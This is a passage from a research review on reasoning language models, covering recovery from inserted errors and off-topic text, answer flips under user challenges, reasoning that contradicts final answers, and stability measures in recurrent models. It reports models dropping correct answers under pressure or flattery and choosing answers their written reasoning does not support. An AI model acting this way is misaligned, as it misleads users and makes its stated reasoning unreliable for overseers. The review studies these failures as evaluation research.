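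The researchers first asked DeepSeek-R1 distilled models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to judge whether each thought was helpful. Most models were good at this, and the large ones were nearly perfect on irrelevant thoughts, but all of them struggled to identify wrong solutions. Next, the researchers placed the same thoughts at the start of each model's reasoning and let the model continue. Accuracy fell for every kind of thought, by up to 92% of its original value.

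The gap between recognition and recovery is real, but recognition was also easier in one respect. The instructions told the model what kind of fault to look for, and the researchers started its reasoning with a phrase about judging the thought. During recovery, the model had to suspect a problem without being told to look for one.

Larger models did worse than smaller ones after short irrelevant thoughts. When the inserted text was the first 10% of a reasoning chain about another question, the 7-billion-parameter model was about 1.3 times as accurate as the 70-billion-parameter one. Larger models also tended to do worse in two other model families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep. The differences between sizes shrank with longer irrelevant thoughts because every model did badly.

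Yang and colleagues read 30 responses in which the largest model failed after a short irrelevant thought was inserted into its reasoning. In 28, it continued with the unrelated problem. In 29, it paused to check itself, but checked only a detail of the wrong problem. Expressing doubt is therefore not enough for recovery unless the model also questions whether it is solving the right problem.

An instruction to look for and correct mistakes changed accuracy by −5 to +2 points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points after wrong solutions and after full-length thoughts about an altered question, but accuracy in these two cases still reached at most about half its undisturbed level. In other cases, the addition raised accuracy by 2 to 13 points.

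Those two kinds of thought disturb the reasoning much more than one wrong step does. They already reach a final answer, so the model only has to stop and report it. In the other study, the model still had to finish the problem after the error, which gave it more chances to notice the mistake.

### Strong models that recover poorly

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested 15 open models by distracting them with their own reasoning about a different problem. They kept the first part of a model's correct reasoning, added the phrase "Wait. Let me think", and then inserted the first 20% of the reasoning that the same model had written for another problem. A model that continued from the inserted text would solve the wrong problem. The main comparison used 200 mathematics problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts.

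The models recovered in 74.9% of cases on average, and their benchmark scores were a poor predictor of how well they recovered. The table shows eight of the 15 models. Its last two columns show recovery when the distraction came at the start and after 80% of the model's own reasoning chain.

| Model | Average on five math benchmarks | Recovery, all positions | At the start | After 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
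| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% | 16.5% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0% | 71.8% | 32.5% | 82.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5% | 79.7% | 53.0% | 91.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.3% | 69.8% | 21.0% | 88.5% |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% | 18.0% | 31.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.6% | 73.5% | 48.5% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5% | 60.6% | 44.0% | 62.0% |

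AM-Thinking-32B had the highest benchmark average of all 15 models but the second-lowest recovery rate. Other models also became worse at recovering when Li and Goyal trained them on its correct solutions. Qwen3-1.7B, about a twentieth the size of AM-Thinking-32B, recovered almost every time. It also recovered more often on programming problems, in 77.4% of cases compared with 43.0% for AM-Thinking-32B.

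Whether larger models look more or less robust may depend on how much of their own reasoning they have already written, which would help to reconcile the earlier studies. At the start of the chain, the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model recovered less than half as often as the two smaller ones, which resembles what Yang and colleagues found. After 80% of the chain, the order reversed and the largest model did best. Yang and colleagues always inserted thoughts at the start, while von Recum and colleagues never cut a chain before the 10% mark.

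The beginning of a chain usually restates the question, and Li and Goyal suggest that this anchors the later reasoning. To test the idea, they repeated the experiment but always kept the first paragraph of the original chain. Recovery at the start rose from 21.0% to 74.5% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, but only from 53.0% to 64.5% for QwQ-32B.

This supports the explanation for some models, but the two runs probably differed in some other way too. At the later positions, the chain should already contain its first paragraph, so keeping it should change nothing. Yet scores there rose by as much as 34 points for one model and fell by almost 30 for another.

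### Why QwQ-32B got such different scores

QwQ-32B was one of the strongest models in the first study but average in Li and Goyal's. The disagreement looks much smaller when its results are placed side by side. Each figure is an average over five positions, except in the first row.

| Study | Inserted text | Problems | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Recum and colleagues | Five wrong steps | Logic | 99.1% |
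| Von Recum and colleagues | One wrong step | Mathematics | 99.1% |
| Von Recum and colleagues | One sentence opening an unrelated chain | Mathematics | 90.9% |
| Von Recum and colleagues | One unrelated Wikipedia paragraph | Mathematics | 81.0% |
| Li and Goyal | First 20% of a chain about another question | Mathematics, solved by all 15 models | 79.7% |
| Li and Goyal | The same | Mathematics, chosen separately for each model | 62.6% |

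The best-supported explanation for the difference between the high and low scores is the content of the insertion. The high score came from inserting wrong steps, and the low one from inserting a change of subject. The second, third and fourth rows use the same problems, cuts and number of continuations, yet the score falls by 8 points for an unrelated opening and by 18 for an unrelated paragraph. QwQ-32B recovers very well from errors about the problem it is solving, but noticeably less well from a change of subject.

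Both studies also tested position, which may explain part of the gap between their results. Excluding the start position raises QwQ-32B's average in Li and Goyal's main comparison from 79.7% to 86.4%, fairly close to the 90.9% it scored after an unrelated opening in the other study. Of the original gap of about 19 points, roughly 8 are therefore associated with content and 7 with the start position, leaving about 4 or 5 unexplained. This split is approximate because the studies used different problems. The effect of position also differed between the studies. QwQ-32B recovered better from later distractions in Li and Goyal's test, but in the other study its score after an unrelated opening fell from 96.6% at the first cut to 87.7% at the last.

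Length may explain some of the rest, but the evidence is incomplete. One sentence is far shorter than 20% of a chain, which is 1,000 tokens in a 5,000-token chain. Li and Goyal compared distractions of 20% and 40% on the separately chosen problems. Over the four positions that both tests covered, QwQ-32B's recovery fell only from 59.5% to 56.6%. None of these studies compared one sentence with a long passage on the same subject at the same position.

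The choice of problems affects the scores. On the separately chosen set, QwQ-32B recovered in 69.4% of cases on problems it had solved in all eight undisturbed attempts, and in 35.0% on those it had solved only once. The 35.0% reflects ordinary failure as well as distraction, since a model that usually fails a problem will usually fail it even after recovering from the disturbance. The choice of problems explains much of the drop from 79.7% to 62.6%, but not why 79.7% is below 99.1%, because Li and Goyal's main set required eight correct attempts from every model, a stricter filter for reliability than von Recum and colleagues used.

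Scoring doesn't explain the difference either, at least for these figures, because both the 99.1% after five wrong steps and the 79.7% count individual answers. A majority criterion would have hidden much of the difference.

Li and Goyal also ruled out the possibility that a model is especially vulnerable to text in its own style. When they took the distractions from other models, QwQ-32B's recovery was almost unchanged, at 77.8%. Another difference between the studies, the phrase "Wait. Let me think", remains untested. It comes before the distraction and could lead a model to treat the change of subject as a correction, whereas von Recum and colleagues placed "Wait" after the inserted text, where it casts doubt on that text.

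### Correcting an error or ignoring it

When a model reaches the right answer despite an error in its written reasoning, that reasoning is useful to someone checking its work if the model corrected the error, but may have little effect on the answer if the model ignored it.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tries to separate these cases. It alters one step early, midway or late in a correct chain and sorts the continuations by whether they follow, correct or ignore the error. The tasks come from GSM8K (arithmetic problems), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (a mixed set of harder reasoning tasks). The table shows the share of continuations that followed the error.

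| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

For the first two models, errors did more damage on tasks where the model was already less accurate. This was true even within MMLU, where the format and the types of error were the same. Gemma-2-9B followed the error in 7.5% of cases on high-school psychology and 53.7% on a set of global facts. Changing a number affected only 3.9% of GSM8K continuations but 64.5% of those on a harder arithmetic task. The size of the change made a difference of at most 4 points.

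This is probably because a model can solve an easy problem again from the question, whatever its written steps contain. On GSM8K, the study classified 94.5% of Gemma-2-9B's continuations as ignoring the error and 1.6% as correcting it. Recovery tests usually select problems that the model solves reliably, but these are also the problems where it least needs its written reasoning.

It is hard to distinguish automatically between correcting an error and ignoring it. When a language model judged the continuations that did not follow the error, the share it labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of its instructions. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed on 97.4% of them, so the distinction is clear enough to a careful reader. They often saw no correction where the original judge had found one, and their labels best matched those from the version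 that gave 89.2%. The study's overall estimate that Gemma-2-9B corrected about 27% of altered chains is therefore probably too high.

The share that followed the error is more reliable but not exact. On BIG-Bench Hard, the grader marked some correct answers as wrong when they were words or letters. In a random sample, the error-following rate was 24% by human labels and 44% by automatic labels. The order of the three tasks stayed the same, with 15% on MMLU and 0% on GSM8K.

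Another reason for caution about the DeepSeek model's low rates is that the altered steps came from the explanation it writes after its main reasoning ends. A model may disregard an error more easily in a summary than in the working that leads to its answer.

Chess experiments provide indirect evidence that a model's answer can contradict its reasoning. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* trained models to estimate in writing the chance of winning for several candidate moves, then choose the best one. Further training rewarded only good final moves. One 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 21.5% to 54.1%, but the share of positions in which it chose the move it had rated highest fell from 97.8% to 31.2%.

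In nearly 70% of positions, the chosen move did not follow from the written analysis. In some of these, the model may have left out an estimate, because the measure seems to count omissions as failures. The same training on GSM8K raised a much smaller model's accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, while the share of answers that matched the conclusion of the written reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%.

Expressed doubt rose in the models von Recum and colleagues tested, which suggests that at least some recoveries involved detecting the problem. In one of their examples, a model generates the words "not quite right" about an invented fact and returns to the conditions in the question. But the doubt scores are averages over many sentences, and the study did not separate successful continuations that corrected the error from those that bypassed it. Its recovery rates therefore don't show how much the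 models relied on the damaged step.

Li and Goyal took problems that a model could solve at most once in eight attempts and started its reasoning with part of a stronger model's correct chain. On a shared set of mathematics problems, no model solved more than 9.2%. These scores alone don't show whether models use the inserted text, because a model could ignore it or read it and still be unable to finish the problem. Even when the text already contained the correct answer, models sometimes rejected it and moved to a wrong approach, so a readiness to abandon inserted text isn't always a strength.

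### Kinds of error, and stronger models

Models also differ in which errors they can withstand. *Fragile Thoughts* gave 13 models the opening steps of GSM8K solutions, in correct and damaged versions, and compared how often they reached the right answer from each. It used 100 problems for each of five kinds of damage, so a difference of 5 percentage points represents only five problems.

Wrong arithmetic, such as 9 × 4 = 15, did the most harm to small models. They lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy, but the losses shrank greatly as models got larger. Size helped less when the solution switched units, for example from minutes to seconds. Even mid-sized models lost more than 5%, although the converted quantities were correct. Small models lost about 10% when steps were missing or when a sentence attributed a false equation to the problem's author, and larger models did slightly better. Irrelevant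 additions reduced accuracy by 0% to 6%.

The 10% loss from missing steps may be partly due to the format. The text in that condition ended with a request for the answer, which left the model little room to reconstruct the missing steps.

Wrong arithmetic caused heavy losses in *Fragile Thoughts*, but only 3.9% and 12.4% of GSM8K continuations followed an error in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. Both studies included Llama-3.1-8B. One possible reason for the difference is that *Fragile Thoughts* used the benchmark's short solutions, in which one wrong line may be all the working the model sees, while the other study used the model's own chains of at least three steps. A model may also rely more on a supplied solution than on its own. Neither study tested these explanations.

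Most of the evidence on errors within a model's own reasoning comes from open models released in 2025 or earlier, with at most 70 billion parameters. *Fragile Thoughts* includes stronger models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it tests how they continue someone else's solution. Yang and colleagues could not run their test on OpenAI's o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the companies did not give users access to the models' reasoning. The recovery rates above are therefore not estimates for the frontier models of late 2026. We also can't infer from higher benchmark scores that newer models recover better, since scores did not predict recovery among the older models.

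## Challenging an answer the model has given

The tests described so far change the question or the reasoning. A tester can also leave both unchanged and dispute the model's answer. For example, after a model answers that Maya pays $14, the tester may ask "Are you sure?" or argue that the total is $18. The correct answer is still $14, so a stable model should keep it. But a model that never changes its answers would also keep the wrong ones, so testers also need cases in which the model should change its answer.

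### An argument for a wrong answer

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 2,052 multiple-choice questions from the 57 subjects of MMLU. They first told each model to write an argument of one, three, five or ten sentences for a wrong option. In a fresh session, the model answered the question normally. If it was right, they showed it the argument, said that this reasoning supported another choice, and asked again. In a second version, they also told the model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session, which was true, but they didn't mention that they had instructed it to.

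The table gives the share of challenges that made each model abandon a correct answer.

| Model | Argument with no stated author | Argument attributed to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

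Attributing the argument to the model raised the flip rate by 7.1 points on average, and by much more for the two smaller Qwen models. The flip rate also varied by subject. Across models and conditions, it was 20.9% in elementary mathematics and 80.8% in moral disputes, perhaps because a model can check a calculation more easily than a moral argument.

The researchers wanted to separate the content of an argument from the social pressure of being contradicted. It isn't clear that they succeeded, because the average flip rate was almost the same with a one-sentence argument (48.4%) as with a ten-sentence one (50.2%). A statement that some reasoning supports another choice may be enough to suggest an error. A control with an irrelevant argument would show how much the content contributes. All seven models ran with their reasoning modes switched off, so these rates don't apply to the same models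 with reasoning on.

For a harder test, Nikeghbal and colleagues pooled the ten-sentence arguments from all seven models and, for each question, kept the one that flipped the most models. Qwen3.5-9B's flip rate rose from 45.8% to 69.4%, but GPT-5.1's rose only from 21.3% to 23.6%. They chose and tested the arguments on the same seven models, so the increase could be smaller for a new model.

### Eight challenges in a row

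Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine reasoning models on 700 four-option questions of general and academic knowledge. Whenever a model answered correctly, they followed up in the same conversation with eight challenges in varying order, none of which contained any evidence. For comparison, they used GPT-4o, the best of the ordinary models in their earlier work.

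The last column of the table comes from the paper's counts of conversations.

| Model | Initial accuracy | Right answers still right, average over eight challenges | Right answers that flipped at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 98.9% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.7% | 98.5% | 5% |
| Grok-3 | 85.3% | 97.7% | 7% |
| Grok-4.1 | 92.4% | 97.1% | 14% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 91.4% | 96.5% | 16% |
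| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 96.3% | 13% |
| Qwen-3 | 89.9% | 95.0% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.9% | 89.9% | 40% |
| Claude-4.5 | 94.9% | 86.3% | 52% |
| GPT-4o (ordinary model) | 78.1% | 91.3% | – |

Claude-4.5 had the highest initial accuracy and was the least stable. Seven of the nine reasoning models kept more of their right answers than GPT-4o did. The paper counts eight, because its main score gives the first challenge more weight than the other seven combined. DeepSeek-R1 scores well because it was still right in 98% of cases after the first challenge, although this fell to 86% by the eighth.

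The paper also suggests that some models used the challenges to repair errors, because their accuracy was higher afterwards than initially. But only correct answers were challenged, so there were no initial errors to repair.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, ran Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on and off, which is a better test of whether reasoning itself helps than evidence from one older model. On the same 700 questions, the model abandoned 12.0% of its right answers with reasoning and 30.1% without. On a harder set with up to ten options, the rates were 17.5% and 37.1%.

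With reasoning on, the written reasoning still reached the right answer in about half of the first flips. In one example, the model was asked where tonsil tissue is found and answered C. Asked "Are you sure?", it reasoned that C was correct but then answered D. This resembles the chess models whose chosen moves contradicted their own analysis. Automatically rewriting the final answer to match the reasoning lowered accuracy, by 2.6 points on the first set of questions. The researchers attribute this to the reasoning text, which also contains the wrong option when the model is challenged.

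More recent models still differ widely. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gives a model a student's correct solution to an engineering problem and the student's claim that it is wrong. On problems they had solved themselves, the proprietary models rejected the correct solution 12.4% of the time. The rate was 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon and 25.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Which challenges worked

The nine-model study sorts the failures into five modes. The first four are classified by which challenge came before the flip. The fifth, reasoning fatigue, covers conversations in which the model kept switching between right and wrong answers.

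| Failure mode | Challenges | Count | Count per challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-doubt | "Are you sure?"; a request to think again | 338 | 169 |
| Social conformity | Claimed expertise; majority disagreement; false agreement on a wrong answer | 337 | 112 |
| Emotional susceptibility | Hurt trust; an insult | 278 | 139 |
| Suggestion hijacking | Proposing a specific wrong answer | 155 | 155 |
| Reasoning fatigue | Any | 239 | – |

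The paper reports that self-doubt and social conformity account for half of all failures. However, the first four counts add up to 1,108, the total number of conversations with a flip, so the fatigue row repeats some of those conversations. Without that row, the first two modes account for 61% of the flips. Those two modes also cover five of the eight challenges (62.5%), so these counts don't indicate that doubt and social pressure are unusually powerful.

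Models differed in which challenges worked best against them. Claude-4.5 was especially likely to give way when told that most people disagreed. Claiming expertise was the least effective challenge against most models. Suggesting a wrong answer preceded 44 of Grok-4.1's 92 flips but only 2 of Grok-3's 39, so the counts don't support the paper's claim that this challenge is effective against every model.

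Some of the differences between challenges may reflect the order in which they were given. Grok-4.1 was right in 98.3% of cases after the fifth challenge, about 92% after the sixth and seventh, and 98.3% after the eighth. This dip would be surprising if the order had varied freely between questions.

### Why reporting confidence did not help

Li and colleagues also tested a defence that had worked for ordinary models. It records a confidence score beside each earlier answer in the conversation, which is meant to make the model more likely to keep answers with high scores. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer.

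The defence did not help GPT-5.1, the only model in the reported comparison. The model kept 98.5% of its right answers without the defence, 98.3% with it, and 98.9% when random numbers replaced the scores. The researchers attribute this to long reasoning, which they say makes a model confident whatever the quality of its answer. The scores clustered around 93.5% and ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

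That explains why the scores carried little information, but the test could hardly have shown a benefit, because GPT-5.1 lost only 1.5% of its right answers without the defence. The paper also gives two figures for GPT-5.1 without the defence, 98.5% and 98.9%, and the apparent advantage of random scores is smaller than the difference between them. Testing Claude-4.5 or DeepSeek-R1 would have been more informative.

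### A model that never changes its mind

Both main studies challenge only right answers, so a model that ignored every objection would score perfectly. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, came close to producing such a model by adding a fixed vector to the hidden state of Qwen3-4B. This reduced the share of right answers the model abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but it also reduced the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not improve.

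The remedy is a paired test, which *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) sets out. The tester first records the model's answer to each question. If the answer is right, the tester objects without giving any evidence. If it is wrong, the tester supplies evidence for the right answer. In the notebook problem, a model that answered $14 would hear that this can't be right, while one that answered $18 would hear that Maya buys only one pen. The test reports two rates:

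| Behaviour | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 0% | 0% |
| Accepts every challenge | 100% | 100% |
| Judges perfectly | 0% | 100% |

Subtracting the first rate from the second gives zero for both undiscriminating models and 100 points for the ideal one. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) uses such a difference to compare styles of rebuttal. A casually confident rebuttal persuaded models 84.5% of the time, but the rate was only 17.1 points higher when the original answer was wrong than when it was right.

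The two halves of the test should differ as little as possible. If the false challenges are curt and the valid corrections are detailed, a model can pass by yielding to any long objection. A stricter version would pair each valid correction with an equally detailed false argument, like those in *Who Flips?*. The right and wrong answers also come from different questions, and the questions the model gets wrong are usually harder. To avoid this, the tester could use the same question in two conversations, writing a right answer into one and a wrong answer into the other, but the wrong answer would then not be the model's own. The test also needs a control in which the tester repeats the question without challenging the answer.

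*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) combines pressure and evidence in one prompt. The user insists on one answer while an accompanying text supports another, and both differ from the model's original answer. The model's choice shows whether it kept its answer, gave in to the user or followed the text. But the text is deliberately false, so the test rewards a model for replacing a correct answer with a false one from the text.

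### Changes in both directions

Several studies count both kinds of change but challenge right and wrong answers with the same message, which gives the model no new information. Any corrections therefore come from the model rechecking its own answer. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and followed each answer with "Are you sure?" or, separately, "You are wrong!" The table shows their counts as rates.

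| Model | Initially right | "Are you sure?": right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed | "You are wrong!": right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 1% | 23% | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 54% | 9% | 23% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 7% | 14% | 71% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 8% | 9% | 19% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 lost more than half of its right answers when asked if it was sure, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse only when told it was wrong. In the nine-model study, however, GPT-5.2 flipped on only 13% of its right answers over eight challenges. That study's questions were mostly about knowledge, and its reasoning settings may also have differed, so a flip rate from one test does not reliably predict the rate on another.

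Saadat and Nemzer combine the results into a single score equal to the average of accuracy before and after the challenge, so losses and corrections cancel out.

On multiple-choice questions, the share of right answers a model abandons is not directly comparable to the share of wrong answers it corrects, because any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but only one of the possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the models abandoned about 42% of their right answers and corrected 12.5% to 14% of their wrong ones. On four-option questions, a model that switched 42% of its answers to another option at random would correct 14% of its wrong ones. These models may therefore have been unable to tell when a change was needed.

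Lee's results are more encouraging. After a challenge, Qwen3-4B could write a reply before giving its final answer. When replies were limited to 96 tokens, the model abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. Switching at random between four options could not correct more than a third of the wrong answers, so the model must often have found the right answer by reasoning.

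However, the challenge itself may have contributed little to these corrections, because the model gave its first answer without reasoning and could reason only after the challenge. A neutral request to work through the question might have produced the same corrections.

Lee also gives a simple rule for whether a challenge helps overall. If a is the initial accuracy, k the share of right answers abandoned and c the share of wrong answers corrected, then

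change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the challenge raises accuracy by 5.7 points (0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136). A more accurate model can lose more right answers. If it starts at 95% accuracy and corrects half of its errors, the challenge still lowers its accuracy when it abandons more than 2.6% of its right answers.

### Does surviving a challenge mean the answer is right?

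If right answers survive challenges more often than wrong ones, then survival is evidence of correctness. The strength of that evidence depends on both survival rates. Qwen3-4B kept 86.4% of its right answers in Lee's long-reply test, and at most 56.8% of its wrong ones. The probability that a surviving answer is right is therefore at least

0.66 × 0.864 / (0.66 × 0.864 + 0.34 × 0.568) ≈ 75%

compared with 66% before the challenge. This is a real but modest improvement, and a quarter of the surviving answers could still be wrong. For a model that never changes its answer, survival provides no information at all.

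### Using stability to decide when to stop

A model can also challenge itself while it is still reasoning, and *SABER* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to save computation. It pauses when the model writes "Wait", a word that often accompanies expressed doubt, and makes two copies of the reasoning so far. The neutral copy ends with a request to summarise and give the answer. The adversarial copy ends with a statement that the reasoning was incorrect and a request for the corrected answer. The model completes each copy four times, using at most ten tokens each time. If the answers are similar enough, the model stops reasoning and gives its final answer.

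The stability score has two parts. The first compares the two sets of answers by dividing their overlap by their combined size, counting repeats. Suppose the neutral copies give 14, 14, 14 and 14, while the adversarial ones give 14, 14, 14 and 18. The overlap is three 14s, the combined set is four 14s and one 18, and the result is 3/5, or 0.6. The second part is exp(−3d), where d is the difference in average confidence between the two copies. The full score is

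α × answer similarity + (1 − α) × confidence similarity

with α set to 0.3 or 0.7. The model stops when the score exceeds 0.9 or 0.95, depending on the model.

Under these settings, the score can't exceed 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 = 0.88 if even one answer differs between the two copies, so the model stops only if both give exactly the same set of answers. The answers within each set can differ. For example, if both copies gave 14 twice and 18 twice, the answer similarity would be 1.

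The table gives average results over a set of mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy with full reasoning | Accuracy with SABER | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.8% | 69.0% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.8% | 75.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7% | 76.0% | 39.8% |

The savings are substantial, and checking for stability used only about 4% of the tokens. The small gains in accuracy are less certain, because Cheng and colleagues chose α separately for different models and benchmarks, apparently using results from the benchmarks themselves. On a set of olympiad problems, Qwen3-8B scored 61.5% with α at 0.3 and 58.4% with α at 0.7, compared with 59.0% with full reasoning. On the AIME problems, accuracy fell by about 2 points for both Qwen3 models.

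Cheng and colleagues also found that reasoning that led to a correct answer became steadily more stable under the adversarial wording, while reasoning that led to a wrong answer mostly stayed unstable. Bachmann and colleagues, however, found that correct answers were not always more stable, and that models could settle on a wrong answer very early. Their measure of stability works like the "potential" described earlier, but counts how often continuations of a partial chain reach the original chain's own answer, whether or not it is correct. They give example curves but no overall rate, so their results do not establish how common such early, stable errors are.

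The two findings are compatible, since one describes a general tendency and the other its exceptions. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) uses a different stability score and also finds that correct answers cluster at high values. Wrong answers rarely score very high on one set of competition problems, but on harder sets such as AIME, the scores of correct and wrong answers partly overlap. Stability is therefore least reliable as a sign of correctness on the harder problems, where a user would most want such a sign.

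Stable errors matter much less for deciding when to stop. If further reasoning would not change a model's wrong answer, stopping early does not reduce accuracy. SABER can therefore work well even if many of the answers it stops on are wrong. Using the same score as a reason to trust the answer requires a much stronger claim. The very short completions are a further reason for doubt, because most of the corrections that Lee's model made in longer replies did not appear in its 96-token replies.

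How early a model settles on an answer depends on the task. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined image questions that a model had answered wrongly. On average, the correct option was slightly ahead before the reasoning began, but the wrong one was ahead after the first quarter and stayed ahead to the end. Recurrent networks can also settle into stable wrong states. Models settled on the correct answer late in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), where they carried out algorithms in writing. By halfway through the reasoning, at most 18.8% of runs in any condition had reached the correct answer and kept it from then on.

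## Inspecting the hidden states of recurrent reasoning models

The tests described so far mainly measure a model's answers. In small recurrent models such as TRM, researchers can also read the whole hidden state at every step, change it, and follow what happens next. Such experiments show that a small change in the starting state can multiply the time a model needs without changing its answer, and that some wrong answers persist under random noise as large as the state itself.

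### Following two runs from nearby states

The basic experiment copies a model's state partway through a puzzle, changes the copy slightly, and runs both versions onward. Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, add a push of length ε to the state, run both versions for k more steps, and measure the distance d between them. The growth rate of the separation is

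λ = (1/k) × ln(d/ε)

The TRM states contain 99,328 numbers, and the initial perturbation has length ε, which is 0.0001 times the length of the state. λ is the average exponential rate per step at which the separation between the original and perturbed states grows. If the separation after 16 steps is a tenth of ε, λ is −0.14 and the perturbation has shrunk. If the separation is 4,000 times ε, λ is +0.52 and the perturbation has grown.

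This rate approaches the Lyapunov exponent as the push gets smaller and the run gets longer. Over a short run, the rate also depends on k and ε. In the second example, the two states are already 0.4 state lengths apart, so they have little room to separate further. If they stayed that far apart for another 16 steps, λ would fall to +0.26, although the model would be no more stable.

### Basins, saddle points and transient chaos

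Suppose the nearby clues in a Sudoku allow either a 3 or a 7 in one cell, but only the 7 leads to the solution. From one starting state, a model puts 7 in the cell and solves the puzzle in a few steps. From another, it tries 3 and fills in a grid that is almost right but has two 5s in one row. It stays near this grid for many steps, then changes the 3 to a 7 and reaches the same solution.

The solved grid corresponds to a stable fixed point. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it, including both starts in the example. The grid with two 5s corresponds to a saddle point, a fixed point that attracts states along some directions and repels them along at least one other.

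The closer a state comes to a saddle point, the longer it stays nearby. Suppose the distance along the repelling direction grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, and the state has escaped once this distance reaches 1. A state that begins at a distance of 0.01 escapes after 12 steps, and one that begins at 0.0001 escapes after 23. The two states start less than 0.01 apart, but the second takes almost twice as long to escape.

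In transient chaos, saddle points send nearby runs along very different routes before the runs settle, while in sustained chaos the runs never settle. The escape rate κ describes how quickly the transient phase ends. According to *Tipping phenomena in typical dynamical systems subjected to parameter drift*, the number of runs still near the saddle after time t is proportional to exp(−κt). With κ = 0.1 per step, half of the remaining runs escape about every 7 steps. *A continuous-time MaxSAT solver with high analog performance* describes earlier work that graded the difficulty of Sudokus by the escape rate of a solver built from hand-written equations.

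### The same answer after very different times

Lai and colleagues looked for transient chaos in four learned models, each on a different task. An Equilibrium Reasoner solved Sudokus, a Fixed-Point Reasoning Model solved mazes, and TRM solved the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The fourth model was Parcae, a looped language model with 140 million parameters, which they trained further on the arithmetic task Countdown.

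For each puzzle, they varied only the starting state, moving it along two random directions to make a 200 × 200 grid of starts. For each start, they counted the loops until the decoded answer stopped changing. On hard puzzles, the map of these counts was often a fractal, with intricate patterns that persisted under magnification. Neighbouring starts could need very different numbers of loops.

The "fractal basins" of the paper's title are regions of starts with the same convergence time. A basin usually means the set of starts that lead to the same solution. By that definition, at least 90% of the starts on each map belong to one basin, because the researchers excluded any map on which fewer than 90% reached the model's final solution. The maps therefore show large differences in convergence time between runs that reach the same answer, but they can't show how often a different start would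 change the answer.

To measure how intricate a map is, Lai and colleagues divided it into small boxes and computed the basin entropy, the average over boxes of

−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of starts in the box with the i-th convergence time. A box where every start takes 5 loops has an entropy of 0. If half take 5 loops and half take 40, the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. Basin entropy rose strongly with the average number of loops that a puzzle required. Part of this correlation may be automatic, because if every start settles within three loops, only three different times are possible and the entropy can't exceed ln 3, or 1.1.

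A fractal boundary also makes the time hard to predict from the starting point. Moving two starting points ten times closer together makes them about ten times less likely to have different times if the boundary is smooth, but might only halve that likelihood if it is fractal. However, some of the models produced "slim" fractals, whose boundaries become simple at a fine enough scale.

The paper also states that an infinitesimal change to the start can increase the time by orders of magnitude. This can't be true of every model tested, because the Equilibrium Reasoner ran for at most 24 loops.

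### Near-correct answers as saddle points

When Lai and colleagues decoded the states of slow runs, they found answers that were nearly right. The Sudoku grids had repeated digits, and the maze paths led into dead ends. Fast runs reached the solution more directly.

They used the fast Lyapunov indicator, which astronomers developed for asteroid orbits, to locate the boundaries between routes. Here the indicator is the largest separation that decoded states from neighbouring starting points reach before settling. The model's proposed answer changed most often on puzzles with high values, which supports the idea that saddle points correspond to failed attempts.

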